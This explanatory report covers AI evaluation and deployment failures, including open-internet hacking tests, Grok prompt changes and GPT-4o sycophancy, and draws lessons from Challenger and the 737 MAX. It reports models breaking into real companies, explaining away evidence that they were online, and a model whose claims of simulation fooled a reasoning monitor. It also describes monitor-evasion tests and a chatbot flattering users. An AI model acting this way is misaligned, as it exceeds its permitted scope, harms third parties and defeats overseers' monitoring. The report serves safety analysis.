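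### Offline tests that were online

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems. The model gets a fictional target and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from it. To measure the model's full ability, testers switch off the filters that would block hacking in the released product. The test is then safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, so testers normally cut the test environment off from the internet.

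Irregular, an Israeli security company, tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In some tests the internet connection was open when it should have been closed, and models from all four developers broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew the connection was open until late July 2026, about six months after the earliest incident Anthropic has since found, which took place in January.

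Anthropic found the problem only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had not noticed anything.

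The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained in September that the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked some. Staff identified them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model in the January test had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit. A misconfiguration prevented it from quitting, so it looked for other ways to finish. Both the test's isolation and its way to stop were therefore faulty.

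Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was a poor way to find a fault like this one. Only six of 141,006 runs were harmful, so even a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the test began would have shown immediately that the machine was online. Anthropic's own list of checks that could have helped includes validating every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs during it.

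Monitoring during a test can work quickly. According to OpenAI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute began a test on 25 July in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Some of the models went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of the alert, although this was three days after the test began.

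Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the open connection to human error and time pressure. He told an audience at a Bloomberg event that staff had not set up the isolation as intended for these tests, and that the fix was simple and took less than a day. His account is plausible but leaves out most of what another company would need to avoid the same mistake. Bloomberg noted that Lahav had disclosed few technical details, even in an 11,000-word blog post in August. If time pressure was a cause, investigators should find out whether Irregular or one of its clients set the schedule.

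The other developers' accounts are similar. OpenAI learned of its incident on 29 July from Irregular, which Anthropic had alerted two days earlier. Meta told reporters on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, but the public learned of this only in September, through reports such as Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

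Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a case in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company or website. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (2026) confirmed this for Google. Because the internet connection was open, the models found the real one. Whoever invented the name could have looked it up in a minute, but this would have seemed unnecessary for a test that was supposed to be offline.

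For weeks, outsiders could not tell how far the problem went. On 7 August, when three developers had come forward, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In September it confirmed that all four developers' breaches were the same issue and said it had told each of them in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four separate losses of control would have been evidence about the models' abilities, but a single badly configured environment shows more about how the companies manage a supplier.

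### When one fault defeats several safeguards

Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. The chatbot checks, which one team built from the same examples, were an extreme case, but other safeguards may share only some of their failures.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. That cause alone disables both 0.1% of the time (10% of 1%). The remaining failures, 0.9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance another 0.008% of the time. In total, both safeguards fail together about 0.11% of the time, or eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

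| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, adding a third safeguard to two makes the system a hundred times safer. But if 10% of failures have a common cause that disables every safeguard, the third only lowers the chance that all of them fail from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the share of common-cause failures would lower that chance far more, even with only two safeguards. A manager who wants more protection should therefore find out what the existing safeguards have in common before adding another.

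In Anthropic's tests, several decisions depended on the belief that the environment was offline. That belief was the reason for running the models without their usual filters, and probably also why nobody watched most of the tests as they ran. The prompt included a statement that the models had no internet access, but this added no separate protection because it was true only if the isolation worked. When the isolation failed, the statement became false and made it easier for the models to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

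It now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is better because it still applies if the connection is open by mistake, although a model may disobey it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. It partly withdrew that judgement in September after finding that the models tended to explain away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. The false statement in the prompt therefore does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

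That later analysis also found a less obvious common cause. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors, including some that read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. These monitors would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. The monitor was separate software, but it got its information from the model it was supposed to check. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

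Nobody has published a good estimate of the share of failures that AI safeguards have in common, so the 10% above is only an illustration. One supplier's error reached four competing developers, which suggests that the share can be high even between companies that have little else in common. A developer could lower it by having a different team, with its own tools, check the supplier's work.

### Changing a chatbot's instructions

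A safeguard can also fail during an update to a running system. Most chatbots have a *system prompt*, instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation. Staff can change it in minutes without retraining the model, and the change may affect every answer the chatbot gives. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, therefore had a review process for changes to the prompt.

In May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to users on the social network X who had asked about something else. Users noticed quickly, and by the next day xAI had reversed the change and published an explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process had been "circumvented". Whoever made the change presumably knew it broke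 the rules, but could make it only because xAI's system let an employee put a new prompt into use without a second person's approval.

xAI had also had a warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that in February the company had blamed an unauthorised change for a brief period in which Grok censored certain sources. Like Anthropic, it had seen this kind of failure before and had not closed off the way it happened.

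In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the added checks would stop a bad change before users saw it. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot a change afterwards, provided that the published text is the text in use, and the monitoring team would shorten an incident.

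Publishing an instruction also does little to show how a model will apply it. Newsday reported that the published prompt told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A careful reviewer could approve that instruction and still be surprised by how the model applied it to vaccines or elections.

In July 2025 Grok failed again, posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the chatbot's instructions, not an unauthorised edit. The update restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. These stayed in use for about 16 hours. xAI apologised, removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

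The May remedies did not prevent this. A review that covers only edits to the prompt will miss a change to other code that adds instructions to the prompt. Reviewers would have to read the complete text the model receives, including anything other software adds. Anthropic's auditors faced much the same problem, because an environment's written specification did not show that its scorer also received the model's reasoning.

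Reviewers should also test the changed system before users get it. Suppose xAI kept a list of 100 ordinary questions, about baseball or recipes for example, and asked Grok all of them after every change. If a faulty instruction affected only 1 answer in 20, the test would have a more than 99% chance of showing the fault at least once. In May, Grok was bringing up the subject in replies to unrelated questions, so this test would very probably have caught the problem. In July, the list would also have needed some provocative political questions, because Grok was picking up extreme views from the posts it was answering.

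### Checking that a safeguard works

The most reliable way to check that a safeguard is in place is to examine the safeguard itself. For a test that should be offline, this means trying to connect to the internet from the machine the model will use, with the same settings. In training, it means reading exactly what the scorer receives. A supplier's assurance or an entry in a design document only shows what somebody intended. Six months without any sign of a problem is also weak evidence, as Irregular's clients discovered.

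Testers should then try to defeat the safeguard. For the training error, Redwood proposes taking a finished episode, rewriting only the model's reasoning and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the scorer has access to the reasoning. Software can repeat this test across thousands of episodes, so it could find errors too rare to appear in the 100 a person might read. The test would still miss an exposure that did not change the score in the episodes tested, so some direct inspection remains worthwhile.

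Anthropic tested its training monitors in a similar way, using examples of cheating that it already knew about. The monitors detected about 90% of the tested methods often enough to raise a serious alarm. The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitors had caught reliably, with up to ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds. After this, about 40% of the methods fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against these monitors. But readers can learn much more about the monitors from the two results together than from a statement that they are switched on.

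A filter that blocks all 100 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, because a filter with that rate would block all 100 about 5% of the time. On a service that receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, it would let through 30 a day on average. The 3% estimate assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones.

When two companies share the work, one named person should be responsible for the whole safeguard. Suppose a developer's test manager thinks the contractor is checking the isolation, while the contractor's engineer thinks the developer asked for an open connection. Both could be doing their jobs properly as they understand them, and nobody would check. The person responsible should usually work for the developer, because the developer decides whether to hand over a model with its filters switched off and can refuse until it has seen proof of isolation.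 Anthropic has taken a similar position, saying it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with its partners on the scope of tests, isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping, and of who must tell whom when something goes wrong.

An owner who only collects signed forms from the contractor adds little protection. Anthropic now expects partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for one elsewhere. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision. The developer could run some of these checks itself, at least on a few tests chosen without warning. This would reduce the risk that a single mistake by the contractor defeats both the isolation and the check on it.

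A successful check applies only to the system as it was at the time. Anthropic's environments multiplied, Irregular's isolation was missing from particular tests, and Grok's instructions changed overnight. Engineers deal with this through *change control*, which requires a second person to approve each change and the relevant tests to pass again before the change goes into use. The software should enforce the rule by blocking unapproved changes, and it should record each change so that staff can reverse a bad one quickly. The rule has to cover the model, its prompt, the scoring code and the supplier's test environment, since a change to any of them can defeat an unchanged safeguard.

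Change control takes time, and people are tempted to skip a slow review, especially when a harmful prompt is already in use. A company can plan for this by letting any two authorised people approve an emergency change within minutes and doing the full review the next day. It should also count how often staff use the emergency route. If they use it every week, the ordinary review is probably too slow, and the company needs more reviewers or faster tests.

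## Deciding whether to release a system when the evidence conflicts

Change control determines who must approve a release, but the approver still has to decide whether the system is good enough, often on conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company makes before updating ChatGPT. Automated tests score the new version on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations check mainly whether a malicious user could do direct harm with it. Experienced staff talk to the model at length and report how it behaves, which they informally call a "vibe check". The company then runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

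When this evidence is incomplete, the decision depends heavily on whether the company requires proof of danger to hold a system back or proof of safety to release it. The company would release a system of uncertain safety under the first rule but not under the second.

Waiting also does harm, because competitors gain ground and users go without improvements. Suppose a week's delay costs $1 million, a faulty release would cost $20 million, and a week of extra testing would find 70% of serious faults. If 5% of updates have a serious fault, the extra week saves $700,000 on average (0.05 × 0.7 × $20 million), which is less than it costs. If the chance of a fault is above about 7%, waiting is cheaper. A company that leaves its users' losses out of the $20 million will skip the extra testing too often.

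### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide, on conflicting evidence, whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case. The update turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

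OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

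OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged such behaviour. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update because the A/B test users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

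*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives an account less favorable to OpenAI. The update, which staff called HH, stood out from the other candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the people deciding whether to release the update may have had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

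The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained, and late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases.

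OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The rule on blocking launches matters most because it applies directly to the decision that went wrong. But it sets no threshold for how strong a tester's concern must be, so a manager under pressure could still decide that "slightly off" is not strong enough.

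### Why measured results beat unease

A manager can put a test score on a slide, compare it with last month's and point to it if things go wrong. She can do none of this with a tester's discomfort, and if she delays a release because of it, people will see the delay but not any harm it prevented. Preferring the numbers is often reasonable, because experts may dislike a new version only for being unfamiliar. At OpenAI, some experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy.

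A good test result is evidence against a concern only if the result would probably have been worse had the concern been justified. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a test of whether people like it. OpenAI's evidence therefore conflicted less than it seemed to, because the users' approval was almost no evidence about whether the testers were right.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose again that 5% of updates have a serious fault, in this case sycophancy, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 30 faulty ones and about 143 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%. Now suppose that trial users prefer 80% of the faulty updates to the old version, and 70% of the sound ones. If users prefer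 an update that testers objected to, the chance of a fault is about 19%, up slightly from 17%. At the costs given earlier, another week of testing would save about $2.7 million on average and cost $1 million.

An A/B test can also miss a serious harm that affects few people. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update would increase that share by half, and the company tests it on 10,000 people while another 10,000 use the old version. It would expect about 7 such users in the old group and 10 or 11 in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the increase reliably, it would need about 110,000 people in each group. It would also have to search conversations for signs of psychological distress, which OpenAI was not yet doing in spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

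When an expert is uneasy about a system, it is usually best to find a way to measure the concern before deciding whether to release it. The testers at OpenAI could have written 200 prompts describing bad business plans and counted how often the old and new versions praised the plans. If the share had risen from 20% to 50%, the decision would not have had to rest on the testers' impressions. The test would have taken perhaps a day or two, and Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

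### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Engineers who opposed the launch of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 also lost an argument because they lacked numbers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching the next morning because cold would make the rings slower to seal. They did not want to fly with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern. He could not. He later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had said only that the cold was "away from goodness". After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,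 killing all seven people on board.

By then, NASA had been flying with damaged rings for years. The designers had expected no erosion. In March 1984, after gas had damaged rings on an earlier flight, NASA accepted a calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches because a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. In April 1985, a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest estimate of the maximum was 0.070. The manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until engineers resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row and again for the Challenger flight.

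Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case, in which each departure from the design became the standard for judging the next. The same pattern appeared in the Shuttle's main engines as well as its boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, describes how cracks kept appearing in the engines' turbine blades. Civil aviation rules treated a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed.

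*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from research on such cases, and the Commission documented all four at NASA.

*Production pressure* came from NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. The Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained NASA's staff and equipment. Such pressure can shift the burden of proof without anyone saying so. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, usually had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which the engineers could not do. A more senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

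*False assurance from past success* appears throughout the flight reviews. Officials called the erosion acceptable because it was within their previous experience, which included earlier flights with erosion.

*Structural secrecy* occurs when the way an organisation divides up its work keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides it. One 18-page briefing on O-ring damage listed low temperature as a concern. The Commission found that by the time the briefing reached the top level of review, it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the launch constraint, the waivers or the engineers' objections.

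Because of *weakened oversight*, nobody outside the project was in a position to ask about them. The Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. At the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

NASA's own records contained the numbers that Boisjoly lacked. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. They left out the flights without damage. When those are included, damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 of those at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. This figure overstates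 the evidence a little, because the dividing line was chosen after the damage was known, but the evidence was still strong enough to postpone a launch.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example of weakened external oversight. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, engineers gave MCAS more control over the aircraft even though it relied on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers had also overruled their own engineers. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing pointed to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

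### Mistake or calculated gamble

After years of research, Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake by NASA managers who sincerely believed it was safe. Over many flights, they had come to see the damage as something they understood. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the launch had at first looked to her like "a typical case of misconduct". Many people have likewise concluded that the managers knew the danger and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, which sociologists call the "amoral calculator" view of how organisations fail.

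The remedy depends on which view is right. Heavier penalties may deter a manager who weighs the risk against the gain, but they do little to deter one who sees no risk. Vaughan therefore argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, using Challenger as her case, that regulators rely too much on punishment. The philosopher Robert Allinson objects in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that her account treats people as parts of a machine and makes the disaster look inevitable.

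Allinson has a point, because some people at NASA and Thiokol saw the danger and said so. Some of the paperwork is also hard to explain as sincere belief. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to the company's project director asking to formally close the O-ring problem, although he was still working on a solution. The director sent the request to NASA four days later. When the Commission asked Russell why he had wanted it closed, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Even so, a sincere mistake can be poor judgement by the standard set out earlier. Seven lives were at stake, and plotting all 24 flights against temperature would have taken an afternoon at most.

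The GPT-4o decision also fits both readings. OpenAI stood to gain from a version that people returned to every day, which fits the calculator view. But a spokesperson said the company watched return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, and someone who believes that would see HH's results as good news for users. OpenAI also withdrew the version quickly, which suggests that it had not knowingly accepted the flattery. Going back to the March version looks more like a deliberate trade, because by then the company knew that version flattered users too.

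### What 24 successful flights can show

Before the Challenger disaster, the Shuttle had flown safely 24 times. If every flight has the same chance of disaster, *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the record rules out only a chance of disaster above about 12%, or one flight in eight.

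Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The flight record gave little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 12% | about 5% |

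The 1 in 25 figure comes from nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, but the Shuttle used two boosters, which brings the risk back to about 1 in 25 per flight. At that rate, NASA would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 100. It would have needed about 300,000 to show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, which would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

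Counting only disasters also ignores information. Seven of the 24 flights had damaged O-rings, which Feynman argued were warnings because the rings were never meant to erode. Officials had noted that the erosion reached only a third of the depth needed for a ring to fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. The engineers could not claim a safety factor of three just because the bridge was still standing.

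The calculation assumes that every flight is a trial of the same system under the same conditions. The cold at Challenger's launch broke that assumption, and a new AI model breaks it more thoroughly because it may have new abilities and people will use it for new things. Suppose a developer has released 24 models without a disaster but thinks each release provides only a quarter as much evidence about the next model as a trial of that model would. It then has the equivalent of six safe trials, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39%. The quarter is a guess, and a developer whose next model is much more capable than its earlier ones should probably choose a smaller fraction.

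A developer may not know which of its past releases were successes, because a chatbot's harms, unlike a Shuttle breaking apart, can stay hidden in private conversations for months. The March version of GPT-4o must have looked like a success when OpenAI was deciding whether to release HH, because nobody was measuring sycophancy. Altman and other leaders had received hints of the problem in March, in puzzling emails from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

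A widely used chatbot produces far more data than 24 flights. Millions of conversations can show quite precisely how often a model makes a common, visible error. They are much less useful for estimating rare harms that nobody is counting, or for predicting how the next model will behave.

### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are operating at AI developers at once, so a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards a disaster. The evidence is much better for some parts of this argument than for others.

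There is direct evidence of production pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Irregular's chief executive also said time pressure was a cause of the open internet connection in its tests. But companies do not always give in to pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered users less, and some of them disliked it for that.

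The claim that past success creates false assurance rests more on analogy. Barkett and colleagues cite research on the limits of standard tests and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. The incident shows that the containment failed, but not that anybody had relaxed it because earlier tests went well. The GPT-4o case involves a related but different mistake, misreading test results.

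Their evidence for structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who left AI companies, including several from OpenAI, and criticised them in public. These accounts are first-hand, but people who leave in protest are not representative of the staff. The GPT-4o case is also a weak example of structural secrecy, because the testers' concern reached the decision-makers. Irregular's tests are a better example, because for months neither the developers nor the contractor knew that the connection was open.

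The evidence is strongest on oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of their own evaluations and decide whether the results are good enough, which resembles Boeing's position. "Erosion" is a slightly misleading word for this, because AI has never had a strong regulator that could weaken. To fix the problem, governments would have to build oversight rather than restore it.

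Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that the full record of this kind of drift exists only after the disaster. They also concede that a developer rewriting its safety framework may be lowering its standards or learning from experience, and that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. Their three historical cases, which include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, all ended badly, so we cannot tell from them how often organisations under similar pressure avoid an accident.

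They usefully propose checking whether developers change their frameworks mainly after new safety findings or mainly after a competitor's move. The first pattern would suggest that developers are learning, and the second that standards are slipping. Anyone could check this against the published versions of the frameworks. Until somebody does, the argument is a good reason to look for drift at a particular company, but not to assume it.

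### Releasing a system in order to learn

Some faults are very hard to find before release, and a developer that waited until it understood every effect of a model would never release one. OpenAI makes this case in the same account in which it admits its mistake with the GPT-4o update. It says that its tests will not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. The update supports this up to a point, since the public found in about two days what the company's tests had missed.

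OpenAI had already tried the update on a limited group, though, in an A/B test. The results misled the company because it looked only at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which can all improve when a chatbot flatters people. After the full release, users described the problem in their own words. The optional early trial that OpenAI now plans could collect such comments with far fewer people using the system. If one user in 1,000 would notice and report a fault, a trial with 5,000 users has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one report. Volunteers may be more experienced than most users and less likely to be in distress, so the trial would be better at finding flattery than at finding its effects on vulnerable people.

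Early release makes sense when the likely harm is small and repairable, staff are watching for it, and the company can quickly go back to a version it has good reason to trust. OpenAI could withdraw the HH update within days, but the version it restored had a milder form of the same fault. The number of people exposed also matters. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its weekly users, about 5 million people would have received it, easily enough to reveal the flattery, and the other 99% would have avoided it.

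The case for learning from a gradual release fails when the first serious fault could also be a catastrophe. NASA could not start with a partial Shuttle launch. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back if the model turns out to help people make weapons. In such cases, the developer has to learn about serious faults before release, for example by testing the system in isolation or with a few supervised users. Feynman similarly argued that because NASA had designed and assembled the Shuttle's main engine all at once, finding the cause of a cracked blade was much harder and more expensive than it would have been if engineers had tested the parts separately first.

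Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing in stages and requiring those who want to move to the next stage to provide positive evidence of safety. In many staged releases, the system advances unless somebody finds a problem. They would also give the power to stop a release to people who do not answer to those trying to ship it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI might have decided to go beyond the first 1% only if the new version scored no worse than the old one for sycophancy and the testers had withdrawn their objection. It would have had to write down these conditions before seeing any results. NASA, by contrast, set its limit for acceptable erosion only after the rings had begun to erode.

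## Relying on a person to supervise a running system

Some faults remain even after a careful staged release, so many companies have a person watch the running system or approve its decisions. A person can notice kinds of error that nobody predicted. But companies often misapply this safeguard, because they can assign someone to the role without giving them any real chance of catching an error.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to recommend which claims to pay, and an employee has to approve each recommendation. To stop a wrong one, she needs a screen that shows the evidence as well as the recommendation, and she has to understand the claim well enough to recognise the error. She needs time to check it, and the authority to overrule the AI without having to justify every delay to her manager. She also has to be paying attention, which is hard after several hundred correct recommendations in a row.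 The safeguard fails if any one of these conditions is missing. Appointing a supervisor does not by itself meet these conditions, even where the law requires human oversight.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

Time is the easiest condition to check. If the employee has 400 claims to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each (28,800 ÷ 400), or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks. To judge whether that is enough, her manager can time experienced staff as they decide a sample of claims without seeing the AI's recommendation. Suppose 90% of claims take them 20 seconds each, and the other 10%, which involve medical records, take six minutes each. The average is 54 seconds, so the workload is feasible. If 20% of claims are difficult, the average rises to 88 seconds, and she can check only about 327 a day even without breaks. She will have to rush, and she can save the most time on the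 difficult claims, which the AI is probably more likely to get wrong.

Someone who reviews 400 cases in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, and some work needs far more. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Doctors with access to a language model took about 519 seconds a case and the others about 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. At 519 seconds each, 400 cases would take more than seven doctors an eight-hour day. Checking a diagnosis may be quicker than making one, but probably not seven times quicker if the doctor is to do more than glance at it.

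A supervisor who has enough time to review an AI's recommendations may not use it. If an independent audit finds that the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, and the supervisor changes only 0.1% of its recommendations, she is catching at most one error in 20.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

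A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong advice. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. Graders who did not know each doctor's group gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

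The trial had no group working without AI, so part of this gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline without AI advice.

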